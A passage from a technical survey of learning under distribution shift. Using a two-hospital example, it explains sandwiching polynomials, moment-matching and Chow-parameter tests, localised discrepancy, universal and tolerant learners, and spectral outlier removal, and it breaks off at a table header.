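A polynomial p approximates a concept f at A if the average of |p(x) − f(x)| over A's patients is small. This puts no limit on the error for patients who are rare or absent at A. Suppose a record consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, A's records are uniformly distributed over all possible combinations of answers, and the treatment helps only patients who meet 20 particular conditions. About one in a million of A's patients meet all 20. The constant polynomial −1 has an average error of about 0.000002 at A, but it is wrong about every patient at B if they all meet the conditions.

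### Polynomials above and below a concept

Sandwiching polynomials for a concept f are two polynomials, p_down and p_up, with

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every possible input x,

and with a small average gap p_up − p_down under A's marginal. The inequalities hold for every input, so they stay true whatever patients B has. Only the size of the gap depends on the marginal. The gap is itself a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of moments, which are averages of monomials, and B can estimate these from unlabelled records.

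The sandwiching degree of a concept class is the smallest polynomial degree that is enough to sandwich every concept in the class. It depends on A's marginal, the allowed gap ε, and whether one measures the gap by its average (L1 sandwiching) or by the average of its square (L2 sandwiching).

### A conjunction of many conditions

Conjunctions on uniform yes-or-no answers have a simple pair of sandwiching polynomials. Let f be +1 if a patient meets all of n conditions and −1 otherwise. Let zᵢ be +1 if the patient meets condition i and −1 if not. The lower polynomial is the constant −1. The upper one is the conjunction of only the first t conditions:

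p_up = 2 · (1 + z₁)/2 · (1 + z₂)/2 · … · (1 + z_t)/2 − 1.

Each factor is 1 if the patient meets its condition and 0 otherwise, so p_up is +1 for patients who meet the first t conditions and −1 for everyone else. Anyone who meets all n conditions also meets the first t, so p_up is never below f. The gap p_up − f is 2 for at most a fraction 2^(−t) of A's patients and 0 for the rest, so the average gap is at most 2 · 2^(−t) and the average squared gap is at most 4 · 2^(−t), however large n is.

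Take t = 5. Multiplying out the five factors gives

share of patients who meet the first five conditions = (1 + sum of 31 moments) / 32,

where the 31 moments are the averages of all products of one or more of z₁, …, z₅. At A, all 31 are 0, so the share is 1/32, or 3.1%. If B's moments up to degree 5 match A's, the share at B is also 3.1%. At most 3.1% of B's patients can then meet all n conditions, and a classifier that always predicts −1 is wrong about at most that many. If each moment can be off by 0.01, the limit rises to 4.1%.

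The learner checks the average of every product of up to five of the 100 answers, which makes 79,375,495 averages, so it doesn't need information about which conditions matter.

This check accepts some marginals that are far from A's. Suppose B's records are uniform except that every patient fails an even number of the first six conditions. B's total variation distance from A is then 1/2. But any five of the six conditions still behave like independent coin tosses, so every moment up to degree 5 matches. A patient at B who meets the first five conditions must also meet the sixth, so 1/32 of B's patients meet all six, compared with 1/64 of A's. The polynomial gave this same limit, so no argument from degree-5 moments could give a lower one for six conditions.

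### Fooling and duality

Sandwiching polynomials come from pseudorandomness, the study of how to replace truly random bits with bits generated from fewer random ones. A distribution is k-wise independent if any k of its bits are uniform and independent. For bits with values ±1, this is equivalent to matching the uniform distribution's moments up to degree k. The distribution fools a concept if the concept's average under it is close to its average under the uniform distribution.

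Louay Bazzi proved in a 2009 paper that k-wise independence fools DNF formulas when k is polylogarithmic in the problem size. Alexander Razborov found a simpler proof, and Mark Braverman extended the result to constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates.

Bazzi's work used a duality between fooling and sandwiching. For a concept f, finding the distribution with matching moments under which f has the highest average is a linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the inputs, and its constraints fix the moments. The dual program is to find the degree-k polynomial that is never below f and has the lowest average under the uniform distribution. The two programs have the same optimal value, so f has close sandwiching polynomials exactly when every distribution with matching moments fools it. In the example with six conditions, the even-number distribution solves the first program and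 the shortened conjunction solves the second.

Moments estimated from records never match the target's exactly, and Gaussian inputs are real numbers rather than bits. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, by Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, proves a version of the duality that handles both. If the moments differ by at most Δ, the average of a polynomial changes by at most Δ times the sum of the sizes of its coefficients, so small coefficients matter as well as a small Δ. Conversely, if every distribution whose moments are within Δ of the target's fools a concept, then the concept has sandwiching polynomials with suitably small coefficients.

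Sandwiching polynomials can be applied to testable agnostic learning. If the data's moments up to degree k match those of the target distribution, the sandwiching polynomials of every concept still have a small average gap on the data, so some degree-k polynomial is close to the best concept in the class on that data. The learner then fits a degree-k polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, a standard method that reaches error opt + ε.

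Because of duality, they also did not need to construct the polynomials. They used classical results about moments to show that any distribution whose moments nearly match a Gaussian's must fool every function of a fixed number of halfspaces, which implies that the polynomials exist.

### The moment-matching algorithm

Without labels from B, a TDS learner has to fit a polynomial to A's labels and then show that this polynomial is also accurate at B. Klivans and colleagues do this with the following algorithm:

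1. Compute the average over B's records of every monomial of degree at most 2k. Reject if any average differs by more than Δ from its value under A's marginal.
2. Otherwise, among polynomials of degree at most k with coefficients of size at most C, find the one with the smallest average (y − p(x))² on A's labelled records.
3. Accept, and output the classifier that labels x by the sign of p(x).

The proof of soundness relies on a transfer lemma, which applies to any two polynomials p₁ and p₂ of degree at most k with coefficients of size at most C. If B's records pass step 1, the average of (p₁ − p₂)² on B's records differs from its average under A's marginal by at most C² d^(4k) Δ.

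The proof of the lemma expands (p₁ − p₂)², a polynomial of degree at most 2k, into monomials. For example, (x₁ − x₂)² equals x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂², so three moments determine its average. In general, the square has at most about d^(2k) monomials, each with a coefficient of at most about C² d^(2k). Each moment changes by at most Δ from A to B. Multiplying these three quantities gives the bound.

Suppose one concept f labels everyone correctly, and let ‖g‖ be the square root of the average of g². The proof that the output does well at B is as follows.

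1. Where the sign of p(x) is wrong, p(x) and f(x) differ by at least 1. So the share of B's records that the classifier gets wrong is at most ‖f − p‖² at B.
2. By the triangle inequality, ‖f − p‖ is at most ‖f − p_down‖ + ‖p_down − p‖.
3. Since f lies between p_down and p_up at every input, ‖f − p_down‖ is at most ‖p_up − p_down‖, even at B.
4. Both remaining terms compare two polynomials, so by the transfer lemma they are almost the same at B as at A.
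5. At A, ‖p_up − p_down‖ is small by assumption. The fitted polynomial p is also close to f there, because it fits the labels at least as well as p_down does.

Let g be the average squared gap at A. If the moments match exactly and we ignore sampling error, the total in step 2 is at most 3√g, and the test error is at most 9g. For conjunctions, degree 9 gives g = 4/512 and a test error of at most about 7%. The full theorem allows for inexact moments and finite samples by requiring g to be at most ε/100. If no concept is perfect, the same proof gives a test error of at most 32λ + ε.

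Completeness is simpler. If B's marginal equals A's, a large enough sample from B almost always has moments close to the expected ones, so the learner accepts. The running time is d^O(k).

This running time also explains the failure for monotone functions and for convex sets in d dimensions. If either class had low sandwiching degree, moment matching would run faster than the exponential lower bounds for TDS learning allow. Low-degree polynomials can approximate these concepts under A's marginal, but for some of them, no pair of low-degree polynomials can bound the concept from above and below at every input and remain close to it.

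### Average gap and average squared gap

The average gap between p_up and p_down transfers from A to B without squaring, because p_up − p_down is a polynomial and is never negative. But the fitted polynomial p may be above p_down for some patients and below it for others. Its distance from p_down is then |p − p_down|, which is not a polynomial, so the moments do not determine its average.

The earlier variable with values 0, √3 and −√3 has the same moments as a standard Gaussian up to degree 5, so the average square is 1 for both. But the average absolute value is 0.58 for this variable and 0.80 for the Gaussian.

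L2 sandwiching is stricter than L1 sandwiching because squaring gives more weight to rare but large gaps. If the gap is 100 for one patient in 10,000 and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.01 but its average square is 1. This hardly matters for conjunctions, since the gap is never more than 2. For other classes, only L1 sandwiching had been proved.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues later showed that L1 sandwiching is enough for TDS learning if the test also compares Chow parameters, which are averages of the learned classifier's output multiplied by low-degree monomials. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an efficient PQ learner that also needs only L1 sandwiching.

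### Degrees for common classes

The table lists known upper bounds on the sandwiching degree. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the bounds for circuits and for degree-2 threshold functions, which label an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. The conjunction bound follows from the example above, and the others come from Klivans and colleagues. The entries omit constants, and those with powers of 1/ε also omit logarithmic factors.

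| Concept class | A's marginal | Gap | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | Uniform bits | L2 | log(1/ε) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | L2 | log(s/ε) |
| Formulas of size s and depth t | Uniform bits | L2 | √s · (log(s/ε))^(5t/2) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform bits | L1 | (log(s/ε))^O(t) |
| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | L2 | 1/ε² |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | L2 | k⁶/ε² |
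| Degree-2 threshold functions | Gaussian or uniform bits | L1 | 1/ε⁹ |

Decision trees work much like conjunctions. We cut the tree off at depth k and replace everything below the cut with the label +1 for the upper polynomial and −1 for the lower one. The two shortened trees differ only for patients who reach the cut. The cut has at most s nodes, and a random patient reaches each with probability 2^(−k), so the average squared gap is at most 4s · 2^(−k). For s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a depth of 16 is enough.

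The bound for formulas uses a different construction, which takes a polynomial within √ε/2 of the formula at every input and shifts it up and down by √ε/2. Closeness at every input is more than sandwiching requires, which is why the degree contains the factor √s. The L1 bound for circuits does not have this factor and also covers formulas.

Halfspaces need sandwiching polynomials of high degree because the label jumps at the boundary, and a smooth polynomial must rise steeply there while staying on one side of the halfspace everywhere else. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that a degree of order 1/ε² is known to be necessary when ε bounds the absolute gap. It avoids this barrier with polynomials whose gap is small relative to the quantity they approximate. The two-case algorithm for TDS learning of halfspaces avoids it by using moments only when one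 label is very rare.

### Concepts that depend on few directions

*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) greatly reduced the degree for several geometric classes. A concept has intrinsic dimension k if it depends only on the input's projection onto some k-dimensional subspace, which the learner need not know. The table compares degrees for Gaussian inputs at a fixed gap of 0.1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

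| Concept class | Earlier bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | k⁶ | k³ |
| Any function of k halfspaces | Exponential in k | k⁵ |
| Convex sets of intrinsic dimension k | None | k⁵ |
| Degree-q threshold functions of intrinsic dimension k | At least doubly exponential in q | q⁶k⁵ |

Earlier constructions for functions of halfspaces started with a one-dimensional polynomial for each halfspace, then added and multiplied these polynomials according to a decision tree for the whole function, whose size can be exponential in k. The new construction works with the boundary of the whole concept at once.

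It requires a smooth boundary, meaning that an input lands within distance ρ of the boundary with probability at most σρ, for some number σ. For one halfspace and Gaussian inputs, σ is about 0.8. When several concepts are combined, the σ of the result is at most the sum of their σ's, so any function of k halfspaces has σ at most proportional to k. For intersections of k halfspaces, a result of Fedor Nazarov gives a much smaller bound on σ, proportional to √(log k).

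The construction has three steps:

1. Replace the jump at the boundary with a ramp. The upper function is +1 wherever f is, falls to −1 over a distance ρ outside the boundary, and stays at −1 beyond that. The lower function has its ramp just inside the boundary. The average gap between the two is at most 2σρ. For one halfspace, a gap of 0.1 allows ρ = 0.0625 and a slope of 32.
2. Approximate the upper function by a polynomial. A classical theorem of approximation theory provides one that is within ε at every point of a ball of radius R. Its degree is proportional to the slope times Rk/ε.
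3. Correct the polynomial outside the ball, where it may fall below f. Adding ε and a high even power of 2‖x‖/R, multiplied by ε, does this. The extra power is at most ε within distance R/2 of the origin, and large enough outside the ball to keep the sum above f.

Applying the same steps to −f gives the lower polynomial. Gaussian inputs are so rarely far from the origin that, for a suitable R, the large values there add little to the average gap. The proof works for any marginal whose tails fall off fast enough, and for a gap measured by the average of any power of its size.

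The new bound for intersections has a better dependence on k but a worse dependence on ε. For an average squared gap of ε under a Gaussian, it is about k³/ε³, compared with k⁶/ε² before. The new bound is smaller when k³ exceeds 1/ε, but the older bound is better for a single halfspace.

For convex sets of intrinsic dimension k, the new degrees give a TDS learner that tolerates noisy labels and runs in time d^poly(k/ε). The earlier learner of Chandrasekaran and colleagues runs in time poly(d) · 2^poly(k/ε), which grows much more slowly with d. But it needs a single convex set that labels all data correctly and has a reasonable share of A's patients both inside and outside. When k is close to d, the new degree bound exceeds d and gives no useful algorithm, as the exponential lower bound for convex sets requires.

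### The number of monomials

There are C(d + k, k) monomials of degree at most k in d variables, counting the constant. For d = 100 and k = 4, this is 4,598,126, which a computer can handle. But the algorithm tests moments up to twice the degree of the polynomial it fits, so testing moments up to degree 4 only lets it fit quadratic polynomials.

For halfspaces with ε = 0.1, the degree 1/ε² is 100, even without the omitted constant factors. A polynomial of degree 100 in 100 variables has about 9 × 10^58 coefficients, and the test would compare about 4 × 10^81 moments. With ten variables, the polynomial would still have about 5 × 10^13 coefficients.

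Yes-or-no answers need fewer monomials because the square of ±1 is always 1, so only products of different answers count. Even so, the decision trees of size 1,000 in the earlier example need polynomials of degree 16. With 100 answers, the test would compare about 3 × 10^26 moments of degree up to 32.

The theorem's tolerance Δ, which is ε/100 divided by C² d^(4k), also increases the number of records needed. For quadratic polynomials with coefficients of at most 1, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, Δ is 10^(−19), and estimating an average that accurately takes on the order of 10^38 records. This bound is pessimistic because it covers the case where every coefficient is as large as possible and every moment is off in the worst direction. In the conjunction example, the coefficients were so small that a tolerance of 0.01 was enough. A strict tolerance also makes the learner reject B over tiny differences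 in moments that don't affect its classifier.

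## Checking the test data against one fixed classifier

The moment-matching algorithm tests Hospital B's records before it has a classifier, so its check has to be strict enough for any polynomial it might later fit. If Hospital B already has a classifier h, the hospital only needs to check the localised discrepancy, which ignores disagreements between pairs of concepts that don't include h.

### Localised discrepancy

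The ordinary discrepancy compares all pairs of concepts. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (2019) fixed one member of the pair to be h. The other could still be a concept that does badly even on A, and such a concept can make the discrepancy needlessly large. In *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020) excluded these concepts by considering only those with training error at most r.

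In one of their examples, risk scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at one hospital and between 0.45 and 0.55 at the other. The treatment helps patients on one side of 0.5. The class contains every threshold rule and its opposite.

| Concepts compared | A narrow, B wide | A wide, B narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Any two | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The true rule and any other | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Any two with training error at most 1% | 0 | 0.18 |
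| The true rule and any other with training error at most 1% | 0 | 0.09 |

If A's scores are the narrow ones, every rule with a training error of at most 1% has its threshold between 0.499 and 0.501, and two such rules disagree even less often at B than at A. If A's scores are the wide ones, such a rule can have its threshold anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, a range that contains 20% of B's patients. The localised distances reflect this difference in difficulty, but the ordinary discrepancy is 0.9 in both directions.

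The limit r must be above λ, or it may exclude the concept that does well in both hospitals. Since nobody can estimate λ from unlabelled test data, r is partly a guess. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger r is safer but can increase the distance.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for testing a localised discrepancy. Their definition uses a neighbourhood function N, which assigns to each classifier h a set N(h) of concepts:

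localised discrepancy of h = maximum over f in N(h) of [Pr_B(h ≠ f) − Pr_A(h ≠ f)].

The proof of the classical bound carries over. If N(h) contains the concept that achieves λ, then

test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + localised discrepancy of h.

Choosing a smaller neighbourhood N(h) makes testing easier but training harder. If N(h) is the whole class, any classifier with a low training error is enough, but the test has to cover every concept. If N(h) is small, the test has less to cover, but the training algorithm must guarantee that N(h) contains a good concept. For some neighbourhoods, this requires finding the directions on which the true rule depends, and for others, reducing the training error far below the test error that B allows.

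### Comparing Chow parameters

The first of their tests takes the whole class as the neighbourhood. It rests on a simple identity. Labels are +1 or −1, so the product h(x)f(x) is +1 where h and f agree and −1 where they disagree. Therefore

rate of disagreement = (1 − average of h·f) / 2.

If h·f averages 0.9, for example, h and f disagree on 5% of patients. The disagreement rises from A to B only if this average falls. B can't compute the average because f is unknown, but f has sandwiching polynomials p_down and p_up. Let g be the average of p_up − p_down at A.

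1. At B, replace f by p_up. Since h is always +1 or −1, this changes the average of h·f by at most the average of p_up − f, which is at most the average of p_up − p_down.
2. Move from B to A. The average of h·p_up is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, the averages of h multiplied by a monomial. The average of p_up − p_down is a weighted sum of ordinary moments. If the Chow parameters and the moments are the same in both hospitals, neither average changes.
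3. At A, replace p_up by f again. This changes the average by at most g.

So the average of h·f is at most 2g lower at B than at A, and the disagreement is at most g higher. The weights in step 2 depend on f, but the test can be run without them. If all the Chow parameters and moments match, up to the degree of the polynomials, the conclusion holds for every concept in the class.

Matching moments alone is not enough for an arbitrary h. Suppose a record consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, A's records are uniform, and the treatment helps exactly those who answer yes to the first question. Let h be correct except on a randomly chosen 1% of all possible records. If B's patients are uniform over that 1%, h is wrong about all of them, but their low-degree moments are almost identical to A's because a random set of that size looks uniform. The Chow parameters differ sharply. If z₁ is +1 for a yes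 to the first question and −1 for a no, the average of h·z₁ is 0.98 at A and −1 at B.

The moment-matching algorithm needed L2 sandwiching because its proof compares a fitted polynomial with p_down. In the Chow argument, only the distance p_up − p_down has to carry over. This distance is a nonnegative polynomial, so L1 sandwiching suffices.

The test can also use polynomials of lower degree than the moment-matching algorithm. For conjunctions on uniform yes-or-no answers, polynomials of degree 5 have an average gap of 1/16. If h has a training error of 1% and all averages match, its test error is at most 7.25%. With 100 answers, the test compares about 160 million averages, half of them moments and half Chow parameters. For a similar guarantee, the moment-matching algorithm needed polynomials of degree 9, so it had to match about 4 × 10^19 moments of degree up to 18. If each average can differ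 by 0.01 between the hospitals, the allowed rise in disagreement only grows from 6.25 to about 8.7 percentage points.

The largest gain was for fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates. The earlier TDS learner covered only formulas, in which each gate's output can feed only one other gate. The exponent in its running time contained the square root of the formula's size, which is 100 for 10,000 gates. The new exponent is a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. That power grows with the depth, so the improvement matters mainly for shallow circuits.

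Chow matching also gave a TDS learner for degree-2 threshold functions. Its running time is about d^(1/ε⁹), so the exponent is about a billion when ε = 0.1.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* uses the same kind of average to remove unfamiliar patients from the set, whereas the test described here can only reject the whole set.

### Dividing a few directions into a grid

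Chow matching is slow when the degree is high because there are so many monomials. If the true rule depends on only k directions, and training can find them, B can look at the records along those directions alone.

The grid test divides the k-dimensional space spanned by these directions into small cubes. Each cube defines a cell made up of all patients whose records project into it. The test compares the share of B's patients in each cell with the share expected at A.

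Suppose first that the directions are exactly right. In a cell that neither h's boundary nor f's crosses, the two rules agree on every patient or disagree on every patient. If the shares match, such cells contribute equally to the disagreement in both hospitals. If the boundaries are smooth, the remaining cells contain few of A's patients and, because the shares match, few of B's.

In practice the learned directions are slightly wrong. A small tilt in them can move a distant patient across a boundary, so B's records must also not be too spread out. The neighbourhood N(h) contains only concepts whose relevant directions are close to the learned ones.

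Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this approach to obtain the first TDS learners for convex sets that depend on few directions. The approach doesn't require the rule to have a particular formula, such as an intersection of a known number of halfspaces. Its drawback is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of directions. Covering the range from −4 to 4 in each direction with cubes of side 0.1 takes 6,400 cells for two directions, 512,000 for three and about 10^19 for ten.

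### Counting patients near the boundary

For intersections of halfspaces, B can avoid the grid by counting the patients within a small distance ρ of the boundary of h and those more than R from the origin in the relevant directions. If training has made h and f agree closely enough at A, they can disagree only on these patients.

To see why, suppose they disagree about a patient x who is neither near the boundary of h nor far from the origin. Then h gives the same label to every point within ρ of x. There are two cases.

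- If h predicts +1 and f predicts −1, then one of the halfspaces that make up f excludes x. It also excludes at least half of the ball of radius ρ around x, and h and f disagree on all of that half.
- If h predicts −1 and f predicts +1, then x lies inside the intersection f. If f is balanced, it also contains a ball of reasonable size somewhere not too far from the origin. Since f is convex, it contains the cone that joins x to this ball. The rules disagree on the part of the cone within ρ of x.

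Either way, a single such patient implies a whole region of disagreement, close enough to the origin to have some minimum probability under A's Gaussian. If training brings the total disagreement at A below this minimum, no such patient can exist. The minimum depends on the number of relevant directions, not on the full dimension d.

With two relevant directions, ρ = 0.1 and R = 3, half a disc around x contains about 0.002% of A's patients. In the first case, the argument therefore rules out an error at distance 3 only if h and f disagree on a smaller share of A's patients than that. The second case can require even more accuracy, because a cone may be narrower than half a disc. Without the balance condition, the argument fails for thin wedges like those in the earlier lower bound, which contain almost none of A's patients but may contain many of B's.

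In the realisable setting, the test error is then at most the share of B's patients near the boundary plus the share far from the origin. A patient near the boundary of h must be near one of its k hyperplanes, so B can bound the first share by computing k distances per patient, which takes about kd steps each time. To limit the second share, B can check that its records don't vary too much in any direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the average of (v·x)² is at most 1 for every unit vector v, then at most k/R² of B's patients are more than R from the origin in any k directions.

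Both checks run in fully polynomial time and replace the pairwise comparisons of candidate intersections in the earlier algorithm of Klivans and colleagues. The list can contain about (k/ε)^(k²) candidates, or 2 × 10^13 for k = 3 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. For boundaries that don't pass through the origin, their algorithm also matched moments and needed about d^(log(k/ε)) of B's records.

### Universal learners

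A TDS learner must accept when the two marginals are equal but may reject otherwise, so its test could reject data from almost every real hospital. If B's patients form two clusters, for instance from a children's ward and a geriatric ward, their moments will differ from a Gaussian's and a moment-matching test will reject them. Yet the clusters may make prediction easier. Suppose they are centred at −1.5 and 1.5 in some direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the learned boundary is at 0. Only about 0.2% of these patients are within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 8% of A's.

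Chandrasekaran and colleagues call a learner universal for a family of distributions if it accepts, with high probability, whenever the test marginal belongs to that family. Soundness doesn't change, so whatever the learner accepts must have low test error even if it comes from outside the family. The families in their theorems have two mild properties:

- Concentration: the records are not too spread out in any direction.
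- Anti-concentration: no thin slab between two parallel hyperplanes contains an unduly large share of the records.

Anti-concentration ensures that few patients are near any of the k hyperplanes, and concentration ensures that few are far from the origin, so the boundary test accepts. The distributions can have several clusters and heavy tails (many more extreme values than a Gaussian has). They need not be close to A's marginal in total variation or moments.

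This makes the training phase much more demanding. Under a Gaussian, about 1.1% of patients are more than 3 from the origin in the plane of two given directions. A heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance can have up to 2% more than 10 away, so R has to be about 10 for a similar guarantee. At that distance, half a disc of radius 0.1 contains about 3 in 10^25 of A's patients, so the disagreement on A would have to be below that. In general, the disagreement allowed in training shrinks exponentially as B is allowed heavier tails or as k grows.

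Reaching such accuracy takes a lot of computation. The paper on intersections by Klivans and colleagues cites a learner that takes (dk/ε')^O(k) steps to reach training error ε', so the exponent of d grows with k. For boundaries through the origin, they also prove a bound that is polynomial in d but contains the factor 2^O(k²/ε'²), which becomes doubly exponential when ε' is exponentially small. An earlier paper had announced a better bound, but its proof has a gap.

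One of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' universal learners takes time doubly exponential in k²/ε to train. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, k²/ε is 40, and 2^(2^40) has more than 300 billion digits. The omitted constants hardly matter at this scale. The theorem shows that one classifier can come with an efficient and reliable test for a wide range of hospitals, but it doesn't give a practical way to train that classifier.

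### Separating training from testing

The earlier moment-matching and candidate-list algorithms each needed the labelled training data and the unlabelled test data together. With a test for a fixed classifier, training and testing can happen in different places. For example, an organisation with labelled data and large computers can train h once, and each hospital that wants to use h can then run the test on its own unlabelled records. The boundary test runs in fully polynomial time, even though training may take far longer.

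This suits how people use pretrained models. Klivans and colleagues point out that users commonly deploy such models without knowing precisely how their own data differs from the training data, and that good practice for clinical use remains an unsolved problem. A hospital could test a model before buying it, without retraining it or collecting any outcomes.

B wouldn't need A's patient records either. For the boundary test, B needs only the limits ρ and R and the hyperplanes that define h. For the Chow test, it needs the Chow parameters of h at A, which the supplier can publish as a list of numbers. If A's marginal is a known Gaussian, B can estimate these parameters itself by drawing artificial records from that Gaussian and applying h to them.

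B can repeat the test as its patients change, but each run has its own chance δ of accepting a bad classifier. Over five years of monthly tests, δ = 0.1% keeps the total chance of such a mistake below 6%.

This division of labour also requires B to trust the supplier. The training error of h goes directly into the bound, and B cannot check it with unlabelled records. If the supplier reports 1% and the true figure is 10%, the test can still accept, and the error bound B relies on is nine percentage points too low. The boundary test relies on a stronger claim, that h and the true rule agree on all but a tiny fraction of A's patients. Checking an error rate of 2 in 100,000 directly would take hundreds of thousands of fresh labelled records from A.

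Stavropoulos makes a different separation for shift multiaccuracy. The method combines an agnostic learner with a test that checks whether every concept in the class predicts +1 about equally often in both hospitals.

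## Tolerating small shifts and filtering out unfamiliar points

A test that compares moments can reject Hospital B because of a few typing errors. Suppose the measurements at both hospitals follow the same standard Gaussian, except that in one of every 100,000 records at B, a misplaced decimal point has changed the measurement x₁ to 100. The total variation distance between the hospitals is about 0.00001, so if both hospitals share the same labelling rule, no classifier's error can differ between them by more than 0.001 percentage points. But the average of x₁⁴ is 3 at A and about 1,003 at B, so a moment test of degree 4 rejects the whole test set.

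With yes-or-no answers, a single record can't have such a large effect, because every monomial is +1 or −1. But the moment-matching theorem still guarantees acceptance only when the shift is tiny. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* notes that a degree-k moment test can reject a test set whose distance from the training distribution is only ε/d^O(k). In the earlier example with quadratic polynomials, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the tolerance was 10^(−19).

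### Tolerant TDS learning

A tolerant TDS learner must accept, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever the total variation distance between the training and test marginals is at most θ. Ordinary TDS learning is the case θ = 0. Soundness must still hold for every test marginal.

The limit on the test error has to grow with θ. Suppose a share θ of B's patients belong to a group that A has never treated. As in the age-60 example, two concepts can fit all of A's records and give opposite labels to everyone in the group. The learner must accept in both cases, so it can't guarantee a test error below θ/2.

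The learner doesn't have to measure the total variation distance, which would take far too long in high dimensions. It may also accept a test set whose distance is far above θ, provided its classifier does well on that set.

A PQ learner can abstain on individual patients but rarely does so on patients like A's. The earlier construction of a TDS learner from a PQ learner also gives a tolerant TDS learner if B allows the selector to reject up to about η + θ of its records, where η is the training rejection rate. The test error is then at most the PQ error plus η + θ, apart from sampling error.

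An efficient PQ learner would thus solve both problems, but until 2024 nobody had one for a class as simple as general halfspaces. Even with Gaussian training data, the known algorithms took time exponential in a power of d.

### A one-sided condition on squared polynomials

The soundness proof for moment matching compares the fitted polynomial p with p_down, and p_up with p_down. Both comparisons require that a squared polynomial with a small average at A also has a small average at B. The average at B can be larger than the average at A, as long as it is not many times larger.

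*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* therefore replaces equal moments with a one-sided bound. For every polynomial p of degree at most k,

average of p² at B, counting only accepted patients ≤ (200/α) × average of p² at A,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A smaller α allows a larger increase, but it also protects more of the patients who resemble A's.

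This condition allows shifts that change the moments considerably. If B has the same kinds of patient as A, but only those with x₁ > 0, the average of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.8. But no kind of patient is more than twice as likely at B as at A, so the average of any squared polynomial at most doubles. The misplaced decimal points violate the condition for α = 1 because they multiply the average of (x₁²)² by more than 300. The condition holds again after the faulty records are deleted.

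### Spectral outlier removal

The algorithm that finds and deletes such records works as follows.

1. Delete any of B's records on which some polynomial takes an enormous value, although its average square at A is at most 1. Few of A's patients have such records.
2. Among polynomials of degree at most k whose average square at A is at most 1, find the polynomial p with the largest average square over B's remaining records.
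3. If this average is at most about 50/α, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the smallest threshold τ for which the region where p(x)² > τ contains at least 10/α times as large a share of B's records as of A's. Delete B's records in this region and go back to step 2.

The selector rejects any future patient who falls in one of the deleted regions.

Step 2 is an eigenvalue problem, which is why the method is called spectral. The average of p² is a quadratic function of p's coefficients, so the worst polynomial comes from the leading eigenvector of a matrix with one row per monomial. For d = 100, this matrix has 5,151 rows at degree 2 and about 4.6 million at degree 4.

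For example, suppose the measurements are standard Gaussian for all of A's patients and 95% of B's. The other 5% of B's patients have x₁ = 40 or x₁ = −40, equally often. At degree 1, the worst polynomial is x₁, whose square averages 1 at A and about 81 at B. B's average exceeds the limit of 50 for α = 1. Ignoring sampling error, the algorithm therefore deletes everyone with |x₁| above 2.78. That region contains about 5.5% of B's patients and 0.55% of A's.

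Step 4 can always find a threshold. The average of p² is the area under the curve that gives, for each τ, the share of records with p² > τ. If B's share were less than 10/α times A's share at every τ, the average over B's records would be less than 10/α times the average at A, or 10/α. But the algorithm reaches step 4 only if the average is above 50/α. (The gap between the two constants leaves room for sampling error.)

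The algorithm rejects few patients who resemble the training data because each region it deletes contains a share of B's records at least 10/α times its share of A's. The deleted regions can't contain more than 100% of B's records in total, so they contain at most about α/10 of A's patients. The loss is smaller if the two hospitals are similar, because no region's share of B's patients can then exceed its share of A's by much. The theorem limits the training rejection rate to α times the total variation distance, plus ε/2.

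This argument holds for any number of outliers, even if they make up nearly all of B's records. An earlier method by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, designed for corrupted training data, deleted similar regions but assumed that outliers were a limited share of the data. Its bound on the average of p² also grew with the degree, and since a smaller target error requires a higher degree, the bound can become useless here.

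The guarantee also has to hold for future patients, and a selector built from more regions needs more data to generalise. The proof therefore limits the number of rounds to about d^k, up to a factor of k and logarithmic factors, regardless of how many records B has.

An adversarial version covers a spammer who sees the genuine test inputs and then replaces any number of them. If the spammer replaces k of the n test inputs, the algorithm deletes at most αk + εn/2 of the unchanged ones.

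### The first efficient PQ learners

For halfspaces through the origin, a PQ learner can use the disagreement-region method instead of outlier removal. The selector rejects exactly the doubtful records, those on which two plausible halfspaces disagree, and the classifier labels every other record correctly. This takes fully polynomial time and uses none of B's records, because the Gaussian assumption about A ensures that doubtful records are rare in A.

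The same approach works for a general halfspace if both labels are reasonably common at A. If nearly every label is −1, the learner predicts −1 for everyone and uses outlier removal to exclude patients unusually far out in any direction. If ε = 0.1, the theorem sets α = 0.05, so the average of a squared polynomial can grow by a factor of at most 4,000. Suppose the boundary is 10 units from the origin, in an unknown direction v. The average of (v·x)⁸ is 105 at A, so the share of B's patients who are accepted but lie beyond the boundary is at most 4,000 × 105 / 10⁸, or 0.42%.

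For other classes, the learner fits a polynomial to A's labels by least squares and uses outlier removal as the selector. To reach a training rejection rate of η, it sets α = η/2, so squared gaps can grow by a factor of 400/η. The sandwiching polynomials must then have an average squared gap of order εη instead of ε.

The table gives running times, omitting constants and, for the noisy halfspace classes, logarithmic factors in the exponent. In the PQ column, the training rejection rate is set to ε.

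| Concept class | A's marginal | PQ learning | Tolerant TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
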